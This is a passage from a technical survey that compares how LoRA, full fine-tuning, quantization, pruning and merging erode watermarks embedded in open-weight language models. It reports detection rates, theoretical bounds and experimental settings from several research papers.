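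For LoRA, the squared length includes only the gradient with respect to the adapter's weights. The sign stays the same, but the watermark may fade more slowly if the adapter can't easily produce the logit changes that would cancel it. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) argues that LoRA approximately preserves the kernel, and LoRA and full fine-tuning performed comparably on the tasks tested. This gives some reason to expect the two methods to behave similarly.

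These arguments are better at predicting the direction of LoRA's effect than its size. Huang and colleagues assume that the structure of K stays about the same during training, and tested their account only on full fine-tuning. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* compared the methods under plain gradient descent, but practitioners usually use optimisers that rescale each weight's step.

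### How a gradual fade becomes a sudden loss of detection

The table below shows how KGW detection changes as the effective δ falls, for 200-token texts with γ = 0.25. It assumes a flat distribution, in which a great many next tokens are equally likely. The detection threshold is z = 2.33, which gives a 1% false positive rate.

| Remaining δ | Share of green tokens | Average z | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
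| 2 | 71% | 15.1 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 48% | 7.4 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 3.4 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 1.6 | 25% |

If the watermark fades by a constant proportion per step, each row takes about as much extra training as the one before. The first halving of δ also halves the z-score but doesn't visibly change the TPR. The third cuts the TPR from 84% to 25%. A durability test that stopped after the first halving would make the watermark look unaffected, though two more halvings would make it nearly useless at this text length.

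Real text has many predictable tokens, so its z-scores are lower than these and the sharp drop comes earlier. Longer texts delay it.

### Measuring how a modification changes the evidence

Shekhar and colleagues analyse the effect of a modification without assuming anything about how it was made. Their main example is OpenStamp, but the formulas apply to any embedded watermark with an LLR detector.

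A modification to the watermarked model can be described by its logit residual r, which is the modified model's logits minus the watermarked model's logits after the same preceding text. If z is the original model's logits and d is the watermark's change to them, the modified model samples from softmax(z + d + r). The residual varies from one position to the next, even when it comes from a single change to the weights.

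The expected evidence at one position changes by

Cov_q(d, r) + ε, where |ε| ≤ osc(d) osc(r)² / 8

The first term is the covariance between the watermark's shift and the residual when the token is drawn from the watermarked model. It is negative if the modification tends to lower the logits that the watermark raised. This is the quantity dᵀΣr from the illustration, where the residual from ordinary training made it negative. The function osc gives a vector's span, its largest entry minus its smallest. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the span nor the probabilities.

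The second term, ε, is the error from treating the effect as linear. The upper bound on this error grows with the square of the residual's span, so the formula gives a useful guarantee only for small changes.

Shekhar and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for residuals of any size:

|change in expected evidence| ≤ osc(d) tanh(osc(r) / 4)

For a small residual, the bound is close to osc(d) osc(r) / 4. As the residual grows, tanh approaches 1 and the bound levels off at osc(d). No tighter bound is possible from the two spans alone.

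The full list of token probabilities is enough to compute the worst possible residual exactly. This residual adds the same amount to the logit of every token whose LLR is below a cut-off. The half-evidence radius is the smallest such increase that can halve the expected evidence. In the flat example with δ = 1 and γ = 0.25, raising every red token's logit by only 0.24 halves the expected evidence.

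A rank-one change to the output matrix can produce the worst residual at any single position, so restricting fine-tuning to low rank doesn't protect the watermark at an individual position. The same change would produce different residuals at other positions, so this doesn't show that a rank-one change could remove the watermark from whole texts.

### The LoRA test

Shekhar and colleagues then fine-tuned OpenStamp versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, both with δ = 1 and γ = 0.25. Their LoRA adapters had rank 16 and α = 32 and covered all the attention and MLP matrices. They trained the adapters for 500 steps on OpenWebText, a collection of general web pages, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Each step used 16 sequences of 256 tokens, or about 2 million tokens in total. They kept the watermarked output layer frozen.

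Each model then generated 64-token continuations of news articles under ordinary sampling. The detector flagged a text if its total LLR reached 4.6, the threshold that limits false positives on the original model's text to 1%. Each unmodified watermarked model generated 500 texts, and each modified version generated 250. The perplexity ratio is the modified model's perplexity on a reference text divided by the watermarked model's perplexity on the same text, so a value below 1 means the modification improved prediction.

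| Model | Modification | Average residual span | TPR | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 0 | 94.8% | 1.000 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8-bit quantization | 1.78 | 94.8% | 1.006 |
| Llama-2-7B | 30% pruning | 7.91 | 90.8% | 1.185 |
| Llama-2-7B | LoRA | 10.42 | 28.8% | 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 0 | 85.4% | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 8-bit quantization | 1.07 | 86.0% | 1.001 |
| Mistral-7B | 30% pruning | 4.42 | 85.6% | 1.065 |
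| Mistral-7B | LoRA | 9.03 | 11.6% | 0.949 |

LoRA pushed most of the watermarked texts below the threshold. The 95% confidence intervals for the TPR after LoRA are 23.5–34.7% for Llama-2-7B and 8.2–16.2% for Mistral-7B, so sampling error can't explain the drop. But these intervals don't cover variation between watermark keys or training runs, because the experiment used only one watermark seed.

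Freezing the output layer did not protect the watermark. Adapters in earlier layers can't alter OpenStamp's change to the output matrix, but they alter the hidden state that this change multiplies. They can therefore weaken the selection of green lists or offset its effect through the rest of the output matrix. Gloaguen and colleagues found a similar result with Unremovable, whose detection rate fell even though LoRA doesn't change the output bias.

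The models also became better at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity on the reference text falling by 9% for Llama-2-7B and 5% for Mistral-7B. In the flat example, a watermark with δ = 1 raises the loss on unmarked text by about 0.11 per token, so removing it completely would lower perplexity by about 10%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing the watermark, and some from better general prediction of web text. Either way, a user who chose settings by perplexity would see no warning that the watermark was weakening.

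### Why the AUROC stayed high

The AUROC after LoRA was still 0.975 for Llama-2-7B and 0.930 for Mistral-7B. Text from the fine-tuned model usually scored higher than text from the original model but seldom reached the threshold of 4.6.

In the flat example, if fine-tuning reduces the effective δ from 1 to 0.5, the average LLR of the model's text falls from about +0.12 per token to about zero, which is still above the original model's −0.11. The text is then about equally probable under the two models that the detector compares, so its total LLR rarely gets far above zero.

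For 64-token texts, a normal approximation gives a TPR of about 77% before this fade and 11% after it, though the AUROC after the fade is still about 0.90. These figures are close to the measured results for Mistral-7B, but the match may be partly luck because real text isn't flat and OpenStamp mixes several green lists.

Part of the loss in TPR therefore comes from the choice of threshold. The original model's text never reached 4.6 in 500 trials for either model, so the threshold is probably stricter than its nominal 1%. In the flat example, a threshold set to flag 1% of sampled texts from the original model would still catch 36% of the faded 64-token texts. It would catch 84% of the 200-token texts, compared with 22% at the fixed threshold.

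A developer could recover some detections by lowering the threshold in this way, but would then have to replace the mathematical limit on false positives with an estimate from sample texts.

### Direction matters more than size

On Llama-2-7B, 30% pruning moved the logits about three-quarters as far as LoRA, measured by average span, but the TPR fell by only 4 percentage points. On Mistral-7B, pruning moved them about half as far as LoRA and had no measurable effect on detection. Even 8-bit quantization had average spans several times the half-evidence radius, which averaged between 0.36 and 0.44 across all conditions. A residual that large could have destroyed much of the evidence if it had pointed in the worst direction.

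The covariance explains the difference. Across quantization and pruning, the average evidence fell by between 0.0004 and 0.010 LLR units per token. For LoRA, it fell by much more, and the covariance formula predicted the fall closely:

| Model after LoRA | Predicted change per token | Measured change per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −0.216 | −0.211 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.182 | −0.167 |

Over 64 tokens, the measured changes add up to about 13.5 units for Llama-2-7B and 10.7 for Mistral-7B, more than twice the detection threshold.

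Pruning and quantization are meant to keep the model's behaviour about the same, and there is no particular reason for their errors to correlate with a secret set of green tokens. The changes made by training on unmarked text do correlate with those tokens, because the watermark is part of the gradient. The measurements fit the illustration well in this respect, but they don't confirm every step of it, since Shekhar and colleagues computed the covariance from the finished LoRA model rather than predicting it from the training data.

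The covariance is also useful for diagnosing a known modification, but not for predicting its TPR. Two modifications with the same average change could have different detection rates if one affected all texts equally and the other severely affected only a few.

The general bounds are much less informative than the covariance. At Llama-2-7B's average spans, tanh(osc(r)/4) is 0.99 for LoRA and 0.96 for pruning, so the tanh bound barely distinguishes them. The limit on the linear formula's error held at all 160,000 positions that Shekhar and colleagues checked but was extremely loose. For LoRA on Llama-2-7B, the average error was 0.046 and the average limit was 91.

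### A risk certificate of 1.0

Shekhar and colleagues also tried to turn their bounds into a guarantee that a detector would miss no more than a certain share of future texts. Their certificate lets an attacker use one set of texts to pick the most damaging modification, but the attacker must fix that choice before the verifier generates a second, independent set.

For each text in the second set, the method calculates how much a residual of the observed span at each position could lower the score in the worst case. It combines these effects across the text, and the highest total in the set determines the bound on the miss rate. With 250 texts, an allowance of about 2 percentage points covers future texts that exceed this total.

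The certified upper limit on the miss rate was 1.0 for every condition, which guarantees nothing because a miss rate can't be higher than 1. This was true even for the unmodified watermarked Llama-2-7B, which had an observed miss rate of 5.2%.

The method is too loose for the modified models partly because it assumes the worst direction at every position. The expected total LLR of LoRA-modified Llama-2-7B was 104 units above the worst case that its residual spans allowed, and the gap for pruning was 92 units. The method is also too loose for the unmodified models, which have no residual, so other parts of the method must contribute at this sample size.

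Shekhar and colleagues measured the residual spans directly because they had the modified models. A developer who has only a piece of text from an unknown fine-tuned model can't do this and would need a reliable upper limit on the span from another source.

### What the unremovability theorem guarantees

Christ and colleagues are much more optimistic about their own watermark, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε to the output biases. They prove that, under certain assumptions, removing the watermark also ruins the model.

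The proof treats removal as a game. A developer adds the noise to the original biases w* and gives the watermarked biases to an attacker. The attacker returns a new set of biases, and wins if the detector no longer recognises them and they are still close enough to w*. The proof uses distance from w* as a proxy for loss of quality.

The main assumption is that, after seeing the watermarked biases, the attacker's best guess about the original ones is a Gaussian distribution centred on the watermarked values. So the attacker may know roughly how large the noise is, but not which tokens it raised and which it lowered.

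An attacker in this position doesn't know which direction removes the watermark. If the vocabulary has n tokens, the noise is a vector of length about ε√n. When n is large, a step in an arbitrary direction is nearly perpendicular to the noise, so only about 1/√n of the step's length goes towards removing the watermark. Christ and colleagues show that the attacker has to move the biases by a distance on the order of εn/√(log n) to remove it. With a vocabulary of 50,000, and ignoring constant factors, that is dozens of times the length of the original noise. The resulting model is far from w*, so it should write badly.

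This first theorem concerns a detector that examines the biases themselves. A second theorem extends the guarantee to the model's text, with further conditions:

- The attacker changes only the output biases.
- The text contains enough distinct tokens.
- At a sufficient share of positions, the model has many plausible next tokens and the attacker's changes have not distorted their probabilities too much.
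- The noise values of the distinct tokens in the text behave as if they were independent.

The guarantee is strongest for long texts and strong noise. The upper limit on the miss rate is roughly e^(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. At ε = 0.3, a text needs about 125 distinct tokens before this limit is informative, and most of the roughly 300-token responses in the experiments had fewer than 100 distinct tokens.

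Christ and colleagues tried to remove the watermark from OPT-6.7B by adding more random noise to the model's biases. When this noise was as strong as the watermark, the detector still detected the watermark in over 80% of responses for ε of 0.6 or more. With noise twice as strong and ε = 1, it still detected the watermark in at least half, and another model gave the text a quality score of 0 out of 100. The results support the theorem for attackers who change the biases at random.

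### Why LoRA falls outside the theorem

Fine-tuning with LoRA on ordinary text violates the assumption about the attacker's knowledge. The gradient lowers the probability of tokens that the watermarked model uses too often and raises that of tokens it uses too rarely, so the training text provides the direction toward the original model. The person running the training doesn't need to know the key or inspect the biases.

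Ordinary text can be informative about this watermark, which favours the same tokens in every context and so distorts their overall frequencies. As a rough calculation, a token that accounts for 1 in 10,000 of all tokens appears about 200 times in 2 million tokens of text. That is enough to estimate the logarithm of its frequency to within about 0.07, if each appearance is independent. The watermark's noise is much larger, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in the tests by Bakshi and colleagues. Token frequencies in human text differ somewhat from those in the original model's output, which makes the estimate less accurate, but those differences are small for common tokens if the model is good.

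The quality argument fails for the same reason. In the theorem, a model gets worse as it moves away from w*, and an attacker who doesn't know the way back to w* has to move far from it. Gradient descent on ordinary text moves the model's behaviour back towards the original, which both weakens the watermark and improves prediction.

LoRA also violates the condition that only the output biases change. Christ and colleagues argue informally that this condition isn't essential, because an attacker who succeeded by changing other weights could use the new model to learn how to change only the biases. They leave a formal proof for a wider class of attackers to future work. Even if their argument is right, the assumption about what the attacker knows would still not hold.

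The detector that examines the biases should still work after LoRA if the user keeps the bias component. A developer could then recognise the model's files even if its text no longer carried a detectable watermark. This would help identify a copied model but not trace text found online.

Christ and colleagues acknowledge the need to limit the attacker's knowledge, because no watermark could stop someone who knew enough about good text from training an unwatermarked model from scratch. They also cite *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), which argues that no watermark can withstand every determined attacker who is willing to alter the output. Its attack needs only the weights of much weaker open models and query access to the watermarked model.

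Their theorem therefore applies to someone who has the weights but very little information about what good text looks like. Gloaguen and colleagues call this scenario unrealistic. It doesn't fit the typical person who fine-tunes an open-weight model, because fine-tuning starts with a collection of text.

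## Decay measured step by step on general web text

Gu and colleagues reported in 2023 that further training removes a distilled watermark. They further trained one Llama 2 7B student for each of KGW, Aar and KTH on OpenWebText for 2,500 steps and tracked the median p-value of the students' texts. This training used about 41 million tokens, a quarter of what the students had needed to learn their watermarks.

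Gu and colleagues almost certainly used full fine-tuning. They do not mention LoRA in their settings, which match those originally used to train the student models except for a smaller batch and fewer steps. They suggested that embedded watermarks might still suit models that users seldom train further, such as finished chat models.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same models

In February 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. They embedded several watermarks in Llama-2-7B, modified each model, and had every version write 200-token continuations of 100 news articles. For each version, they measured the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate, and the median perplexity to check that the model still wrote well. They fine-tuned on OpenWebText, using 32 sequences of 512 tokens per step. The learning rate rose to 10⁻⁵ over the first 500 steps and then declined.

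These are the TPRs for three of the watermarks:

| Watermark | Before fine-tuning | LoRA, 500 steps | LoRA, 2,500 steps | Full, 500 steps | Full, 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled KGW | 99% | 76% | 52% | 35% | 22% |
| Distilled KTH | 81% | 14% | 13% | 9% | 10% |
| Unremovable | 98% | 94% | 62% | 24% | 23% |

GaussMark's true positive rate fell from 99% to 86% after 500 LoRA steps. Under full fine-tuning, it fell to 48% after 500 steps and 29% after 2,500.

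For distilled KGW, the full fine-tuning run nearly replicates the 2023 experiment. It uses the same corpus, batch size, sequence length, peak learning rate and number of steps, and differs only in the optimiser and warm-up. The TPR of 22% is well above the 5% that the detector would flag by chance, so a little of the watermark remained, but too little to be of practical use for identifying single texts of this length.

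Distilled KTH started at only 81%, so it had little strength to lose, and 500 steps of LoRA removed nearly all of it. Gu and colleagues had reached an AUROC of 1.00 with a similar version, after cutting their training sequences to 256 tokens to match the length of KTH's secret sequence. Gloaguen and colleagues list 512-token sequences for their distillation, which may explain why their watermark started weaker.

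Fine-tuning did not make the models' text worse. Over 2,500 LoRA steps, the median perplexity of their text fell from 6.6 to 5.5 for distilled KGW and from 9.7 to 5.8 for distilled KTH. For Unremovable, it barely changed, from 7.5 to 7.4, while TPR dropped by more than a third.

### What 100 texts can establish

With 100 texts, the 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 83% for a TPR of 76% and about 42% to 62% for a TPR of 52%. The decline in distilled KGW between 500 and 2,500 LoRA steps is therefore real, and so are the gaps between LoRA and full fine-tuning for distilled KGW and Unremovable. But Unremovable's lead over distilled KGW after 2,500 LoRA steps (62% against 52%) could easily be due to chance. Distilled KTH's TPRs of 9% and 10% after full fine-tuning are hard to tell apart from the false positive rate.

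These intervals account only for variation from the choice of texts. A different watermark key or training run could shift the results further, and Gloaguen and colleagues give only one figure for each combination. The variation between runs can be large. Bakshi and colleagues repeated their detection tests with three random seeds, and before any fine-tuning, GaussMark's TPR on scientific papers was 64%, plus or minus 28 percentage points.

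### Why LoRA was slower

LoRA removed less of the watermark than full fine-tuning at every step count. Distilled KGW was easier to detect after 2,500 steps of LoRA than after 500 steps of full fine-tuning. Both treatments used the same learning rate, so these results don't show that LoRA inherently removes less of a watermark.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Optimisers of the kind used here move each trained number by about the learning rate η at every step, however large or small its gradient is. In full fine-tuning, the trained numbers are the entries of W, so each entry moves by about η. In LoRA, the entries of B move by about η. An entry of W then changes by the sum of 16 products, each a change in B times an entry of A, multiplied by α/r, which is 2. Under a common way of initialising A, its entries have a typical size of 0.009 for a matrix 4096 wide. The products have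 mixed signs and partly cancel, so the sum grows with √16 instead of 16:

change in W per step ≈ 2 × √16 × 0.009 × η ≈ 0.07η

Early in training, LoRA changes each entry of W about one-fourteenth as fast as full fine-tuning does. Small changes that work together can still have a large effect on the output, but the estimate is consistent with the tenfold difference in the best learning rates that Thinking Machines found. Restricting the adapters to the attention matrices probably slowed the watermark's decay further.

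### Training cancels the watermark without erasing it

Unremovable still has a TPR of 94% after 500 LoRA steps. To explain this, Gloaguen and colleagues point out that the adapter can't modify the output bias, where the watermark is. But the published settings suggest that full fine-tuning could barely modify the bias either.

The learning rates add up to about 0.0025 over the first 500 steps and, assuming the schedule ends at zero, about 0.0125 over all 2,500. A bias entry could therefore move by roughly 0.01 in the whole run, while the random numbers that make up the watermark have a standard deviation of 0.6. Full fine-tuning must have left these numbers almost unchanged, yet the TPR fell to 24% within 500 steps.

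The other weights must have changed to compensate, probably those in the unembedding matrix. Each logit is a sum of 4,096 products, so very small coordinated changes along one row can add up to a shift that offsets the bias. Full fine-tuning could change this matrix, while the attention-only adapter could affect the logits only through the hidden state, which may be why the gap between the two treatments is so wide for Unremovable.

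GaussMark shows the same pattern less starkly. Its noise had a standard deviation of 0.018, so 500 steps of full fine-tuning could directly undo at most about a seventh of a typical noise value, yet the TPR fell by half. Shekhar and colleagues' 500-step test of OpenStamp also fits this pattern, since most detections were lost even though the output layer was frozen.

It follows that a developer can't make a watermark durable merely by putting it in weights that fine-tuning is unlikely to touch.

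### MarkTune under LoRA

*MarkTune* repeated the LoRA test at a stricter FPR of 1%, fine-tuning for 1,500 steps on a part of OpenWebText that MarkTune's own training had not used. The adapters could change the matrix that holds the watermark. At the end, the MarkTune watermark still had substantial detection power, while GaussMark and distilled KGW did not.

The table gives MarkTune's TPR on Qwen3-4B. The last two columns come from a variant that skips the Gaussian noise and applies reinforcement learning directly to the original model, with either a light or a heavy penalty for poor text.

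| LoRA steps | MarkTune | No initial noise, light penalty | No initial noise, heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% | 95.2% | 81.2% |
| 300 | 89.2% | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| 900 | 78.4% | 66.8% | 52.2% |
| 1,500 | 73.0% | 49.6% | 38.4% |

With 500 texts per measurement, the sampling error on the final figure for MarkTune is about 4 percentage points either way.

*MarkTune* attributes its watermark's advantage over GaussMark and distilled KGW to a stronger start rather than slower decay, and claims only that its TPR falls no faster than theirs. Measurements taken before the fine-tuning support this explanation. On Qwen3-4B, the median p-value of MarkTune's texts was about 10⁻⁵·⁹, compared with 10⁻³·⁹ for GaussMark and 10⁻³·¹ for distilled KGW. These p-values correspond to scores of about 4.7, 3.7 and 3.1 standard deviations, and the threshold for a 1% FPR is 2.3. If fine-tuning halved all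 three scores, a typical MarkTune text would be right at the threshold and typical texts from the other two would fall below it.

Another experiment in the same paper used GaussMark on Qwen3-4B with noise 60% stronger than in the main comparison, which raised the starting TPR to 97.0%. Full fine-tuning on OpenWebText then lowered it to 88.8% after 200 steps and 72.6% after 1,000. This is close to MarkTune's decline under LoRA, even though full fine-tuning usually weakens watermarks more. The full fine-tuning run used half the peak learning rate, so the two runs aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign that GaussMark decays faster than MarkTune when both start at a similar TPR. MarkTune reaches that TPR with a lower perplexity, 5.04 compared with 5.79 for the stronger GaussMark.

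The variant without initial noise complicates this account. With the light penalty, its TPR and AUROC started almost equal to MarkTune's, but after 1,500 steps its TPR was more than 20 points lower. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for watermarked and unwatermarked texts, these TPRs correspond to a 29% loss in average score for MarkTune and a 42% loss for the variant, or 37% for the variant with the heavy penalty. So the way a developer embeds a watermark seems to have a moderate effect on how quickly it decays.

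Repetition may account for some of the difference. With the light penalty, 16% of the three-token sequences in the variant's texts were repeats, compared with 3% for MarkTune. A model that has learned to score well by repeating itself is likely to stop doing so when it trains on ordinary web pages.

### OpenStamp under LoRA

Bakshi and colleagues ran a longer test of OpenStamp on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained LoRA adapters for 2,500 steps, about 60 million tokens, and measured the TPR at a 1% FPR every 500 steps. The adapters covered all the linear layers and the unembedding matrix, so training could act directly on the weights OpenStamp modifies. Every watermark became harder to detect as training went on, but OpenStamp remained easier to detect than GaussMark, distilled KGW and Unremovable on both models.

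This result leaves it unclear whether OpenStamp's watermark is more durable, because the methods compared differ in both watermark and detector. OpenStamp's detector uses the LLR, while each of the other methods used its own detector. The LLR also improves detection for those methods before any fine-tuning, so rescoring the fine-tuned models' texts with it would show how much of OpenStamp's lead comes from its detector.

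There is good evidence that newer watermarks start out stronger, but little evidence that they decay more slowly, and most of it comes from one comparison between MarkTune and a variant of itself. A stronger start only delays removal, because users decide how long to train.

### Why step counts do not compare across papers

The three LoRA tests look alike at first. All of them used OpenWebText for training and 200-token continuations of news articles for detection. The treatments differ in almost everything else:

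| | Gloaguen and colleagues | *MarkTune* | Bakshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices with adapters | Attention | MLP and unembedding | Attention, MLP and unembedding |
| Rank | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Numbers trained in Llama-2-7B | 17 million | 12 million | 41 million |
| Peak learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Tokens per step | 16,384 | 32,768 | 24,576 |
| Longest run | 2,500 steps, 41 million tokens | 1,500 steps, 49 million tokens | 2,500 steps, 61 million tokens |
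| Texts per measurement | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| FPR | 5% | 1% | 1% |

Counting tokens instead of steps doesn't solve the problem. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but with these optimisers the distance the weights move depends mainly on the number of steps and the learning rate. Shekhar and colleagues' LoRA run used only about 2 million tokens, yet watermark detection fell steeply, partly because they measured it on 64-token texts with a strict threshold.

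Changing the FPR alone can change the TPR a lot. In a separate experiment on the small model GPT-2, Gloaguen and colleagues found that a fine-tuned version of distilled KGW had a TPR of 73% at a 5% FPR but only 47% at 1%. Under the bell-curve assumption, the 76% and 52% they measured for distilled KGW after LoRA on Llama-2-7B would become about 51% and 26% at a 1% FPR. So MarkTune's 73% after 1,500 steps is a much better result than distilled KGW's 76% after 500.

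Longer texts, by contrast, make the watermark easier to detect. By the same approximation, the 52% detection rate for 200-token texts would rise to about 77% for 400-token texts at the same 5% FPR. The watermark would therefore seem more durable to a teacher checking essays than to a platform checking short posts, even if the same fine-tuned model wrote both.

Steps within a single run also differ in size, because all three tests reduced the learning rate along a cosine curve, which makes the last steps very small. If the schedule ends at zero, the final 600 of MarkTune's 1,500 steps supply about 15% of the run's total learning rate, and the 600 before them supply about 65%. The TPR fell by 5.4 points in the final stretch and 10.8 points in the one before, so the decay slowed less than the learning rate did. In Bakshi and colleagues' run, the last 500 steps supply about 2% of the total. A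 curve that levels off near the end of such a run is no evidence that the rest of the watermark is safe, and a second run with a fresh schedule could restart the decline.

Each of these tests used one rank and one learning rate, and all of them kept the ratio α/r at 2, so they can't show how strongly rank or learning rate affects the loss of the watermark. This gap matters most for the learning rate, because the watermark would probably fade sooner at the higher rates that suit LoRA. The effect of rank is harder to predict. A higher rank gives the adapter more ways to cancel the watermark, but rank 8 may already be enough if the cancellation needs only a few directions.

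These measurements also rely on a single dataset, OpenWebText, which was used to train the distilled watermarks, MarkTune, and OpenStamp's list-selecting matrices. Fine-tuning on similar text may be unusually effective at reversing that training, so other web collections could give somewhat different curves.

### Quantization, pruning and merging

Quantization and pruning damage watermarks much less than fine-tuning does. When Gloaguen and colleagues stored the weights at 8 or 4 bits, the TPR stayed at 98–99% for distilled KGW and Unremovable and at 95% or more for GaussMark. Bakshi and colleagues got similar results at their stricter FPR. OpenStamp lost nothing, and the largest fall for any method was about 4 points, for GaussMark on Mistral-7B.

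Pruning half of the weights left distilled KGW at 98–100% and GaussMark at 91–97%, depending on the pruning method. It also raised the median perplexity of GaussMark's text from 7.5 to more than 10. Pruning made the text worse but mostly preserved the watermarks, whereas fine-tuning did the opposite.

Gloaguen and colleagues also merged each watermarked model with the original by interpolating between their weights. Ordinary users couldn't do this, because the developer keeps the original private. The researchers chose this test because it is reproducible and harsher than the merges people usually make, which combine models that all descend from the watermarked one. Halfway between the two models, distilled KGW had a TPR of 50%, about the same as after 2,500 steps of LoRA.

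For Unremovable, merging also provides a scale for measuring how much of the watermark fine-tuning leaves. The watermarked and original models differ only in the output bias, so a merge simply shrinks the noise by a known factor:

| Share of the noise remaining | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 71% | 93% |
| 45% | 83% |
| 16% | 35% |

On this scale, the TPR of 94% after 500 LoRA steps corresponds to a watermark at roughly 70% of its original strength, and a TPR of 62% after 2,500 steps corresponds to between 16% and 45%. Full fine-tuning reduced the watermark to about 16% or less within the first 500 steps. The conversion is approximate because fine-tuning also changes what the model writes about and how predictable its text is. But it suggests that LoRA had removed close to a third of the watermark when the TPR had dropped by only 4 points.

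## Results with mathematics, instruction and preference data

Users who adapt a model to a particular job usually train it on material such as worked maths problems or example conversations, not general web pages. In the published tests, LoRA on this kind of data often removes much of the watermark from the kind of text the user trained the model to write, but has little effect on the watermark in unrelated text such as news articles.

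### Training on mathematics, testing on news

Gloaguen and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning tests with OpenMathInstruct, a collection of 1.8 million maths problems with solutions. They kept the adapters, learning rate and step counts from their web-text runs. To fit whole solutions, they allowed up to 2,048 tokens per example, and they added two new tokens to mark the instruction format. The fine-tuned models then continued news articles, as before. These are the TPRs at a 5% FPR:

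| Watermark | Before fine-tuning | LoRA, 500 steps | LoRA, 2,500 steps | Full, 500 steps | Full, 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled KGW | 99% | 99% | 99% | 75% | 55% |
| GaussMark | 99% | 97% | 96% | 69% | 66% |
| Unremovable | 98% | 98% | 95% | 67% | 51% |
| Distilled KTH | 81% | 58% | 47% | 18% | 12% |

After 2,500 LoRA steps, the detector still caught 99% of the news text from the distilled KGW model, compared with 52% after the same number of steps on web text. The adapters and learning rate were identical, so the data must explain the difference. News articles contain neither worked solutions nor the new instruction tokens, so the model's shared weights probably linked them only weakly to the training text.

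A watermark can weaken even if its TPR stays at 99%. Weakening is easier to detect in distilled KTH because its TPR started at only 81%. Under LoRA it fell to 47%, which corresponds to a loss of nearly 40% of the average score if scores follow a bell curve. LoRA on mathematics may therefore have weakened the other watermarks on news text too, without pushing many texts below the threshold.

Full fine-tuning damaged the watermark much more than LoRA did, perhaps partly because it made the model's text more predictable. The median perplexity of the distilled KGW model's news text fell from 6.6 to 4.6 under full fine-tuning but only to 6.5 under LoRA.

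Whether the watermark survives better in text unrelated to the fine-tuning data may also depend on the model. When Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with distilled KGW for 2,500 steps, the TPR on news was 66% after training on mathematics and 73% after training on web text. With 1,000 texts per measurement, this difference is unlikely to be chance. In this much smaller model, training on mathematics weakened the watermark in news text at least as much as training on web pages did.

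### Testing on mathematics as well

Someone who trains a model on maths problems will probably use it to solve maths problems, so Gloaguen and colleagues also had their fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models write 200-token answers to questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. None of the watermarks was durable on these answers. A developer who tested the same models only on news articles could conclude that the watermark had survived, even though most of the text users generated would no longer carry a detectable signal.

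### Instruction data

Bakshi and colleagues found a similar split with Alpaca, a dataset of about 52,000 instructions with answers, which people use to teach a model that only continues text to follow requests. They trained LoRA adapters for a single pass through the data, which is only about 400 steps at 128 examples per step. The adapters covered the attention and MLP matrices but not the unembedding matrix, which their web-text runs had included.

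These runs fine-tuned the model only mildly. They used the same optimiser and learning rate as the web-text runs, and if they also used the same 500-step warm-up, training ended before the learning rate reached its peak.

They then tested the models on news articles and on AlpacaEval, a separate set of instructions. The table gives the TPR at a 1% FPR for Llama-2-7B:

| Watermark | News, before | News, after | Instruction answers, after |
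|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled KGW | 98.6% | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| GaussMark | 84.6% | 77.5% | 30.1% |
| Unremovable | 99.4% | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| OpenStamp | 99.8% | 100.0% | 69.9% |

On news text, no watermark's TPR fell by more than about 7 percentage points. On instruction answers, every watermark had a much lower TPR, and distilled KGW was close to useless. Mistral-7B followed the same pattern. OpenStamp had a TPR of 99.8% on news text but 45.4% on instruction answers, while Unremovable had 93.9% and 58.9%.

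The 9.0% for distilled KGW is an average over three random seeds, and the results varied greatly. Bakshi and colleagues report a spread of plus or minus 13.5 points. If that is a standard deviation, one seed must have had a TPR of about 25% and the other two 2% or less. The watermark did badly with all three seeds, but a single run could have given a noticeably different impression.

OpenStamp and Unremovable performed too similarly on the Llama-2-7B answers to rank, but Bakshi and colleagues gave only OpenStamp the advantage of the LLR detector. Unremovable might have been clearly ahead if they had scored both methods with it.

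### Lost in training, or weak from the start?

Fine-tuning may have caused the low scores on instruction answers by removing the watermark from this kind of text, or the text may have carried little of it even before fine-tuning. Many instructions have short or nearly fixed answers, which leave little room for a watermark.

To separate these explanations, we would need the detection rate for instruction answers before fine-tuning, which Bakshi and colleagues don't report. Their 98.6% is for news, so the 9.0% can't be read as a fall from it.

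The missing baseline matters most for distilled KGW. Its student model learns the watermark from examples, usually web pages, and may reproduce it poorly in other kinds of text. Its TPR on Python code was very low even before fine-tuning. OpenStamp and Unremovable change the output layer directly, so they affect instruction answers even if the training data contained none. Some of their lead over distilled KGW in the Alpaca test may therefore have existed before fine-tuning.

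Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) provide a better baseline for mathematics in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*. They distilled KGW into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already followed instructions, using data that included mathematics, code and German as well as English web text. Before further training, the detector caught 98.7% of the model's English text and 95.8% of its answers to GSM8K questions, both at a 1% FPR. Maths answers can therefore carry a strong embedded watermark if the developer includes mathematics in the distillation data.

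Scharff and colleagues then fine-tuned watermarked models on mathematics or German. The TPR fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on average in the fine-tuning domain, and to between 28% and 40% elsewhere. The watermark was easy to detect in maths answers before fine-tuning, so the predictable wording of maths problems can't explain most of this loss.

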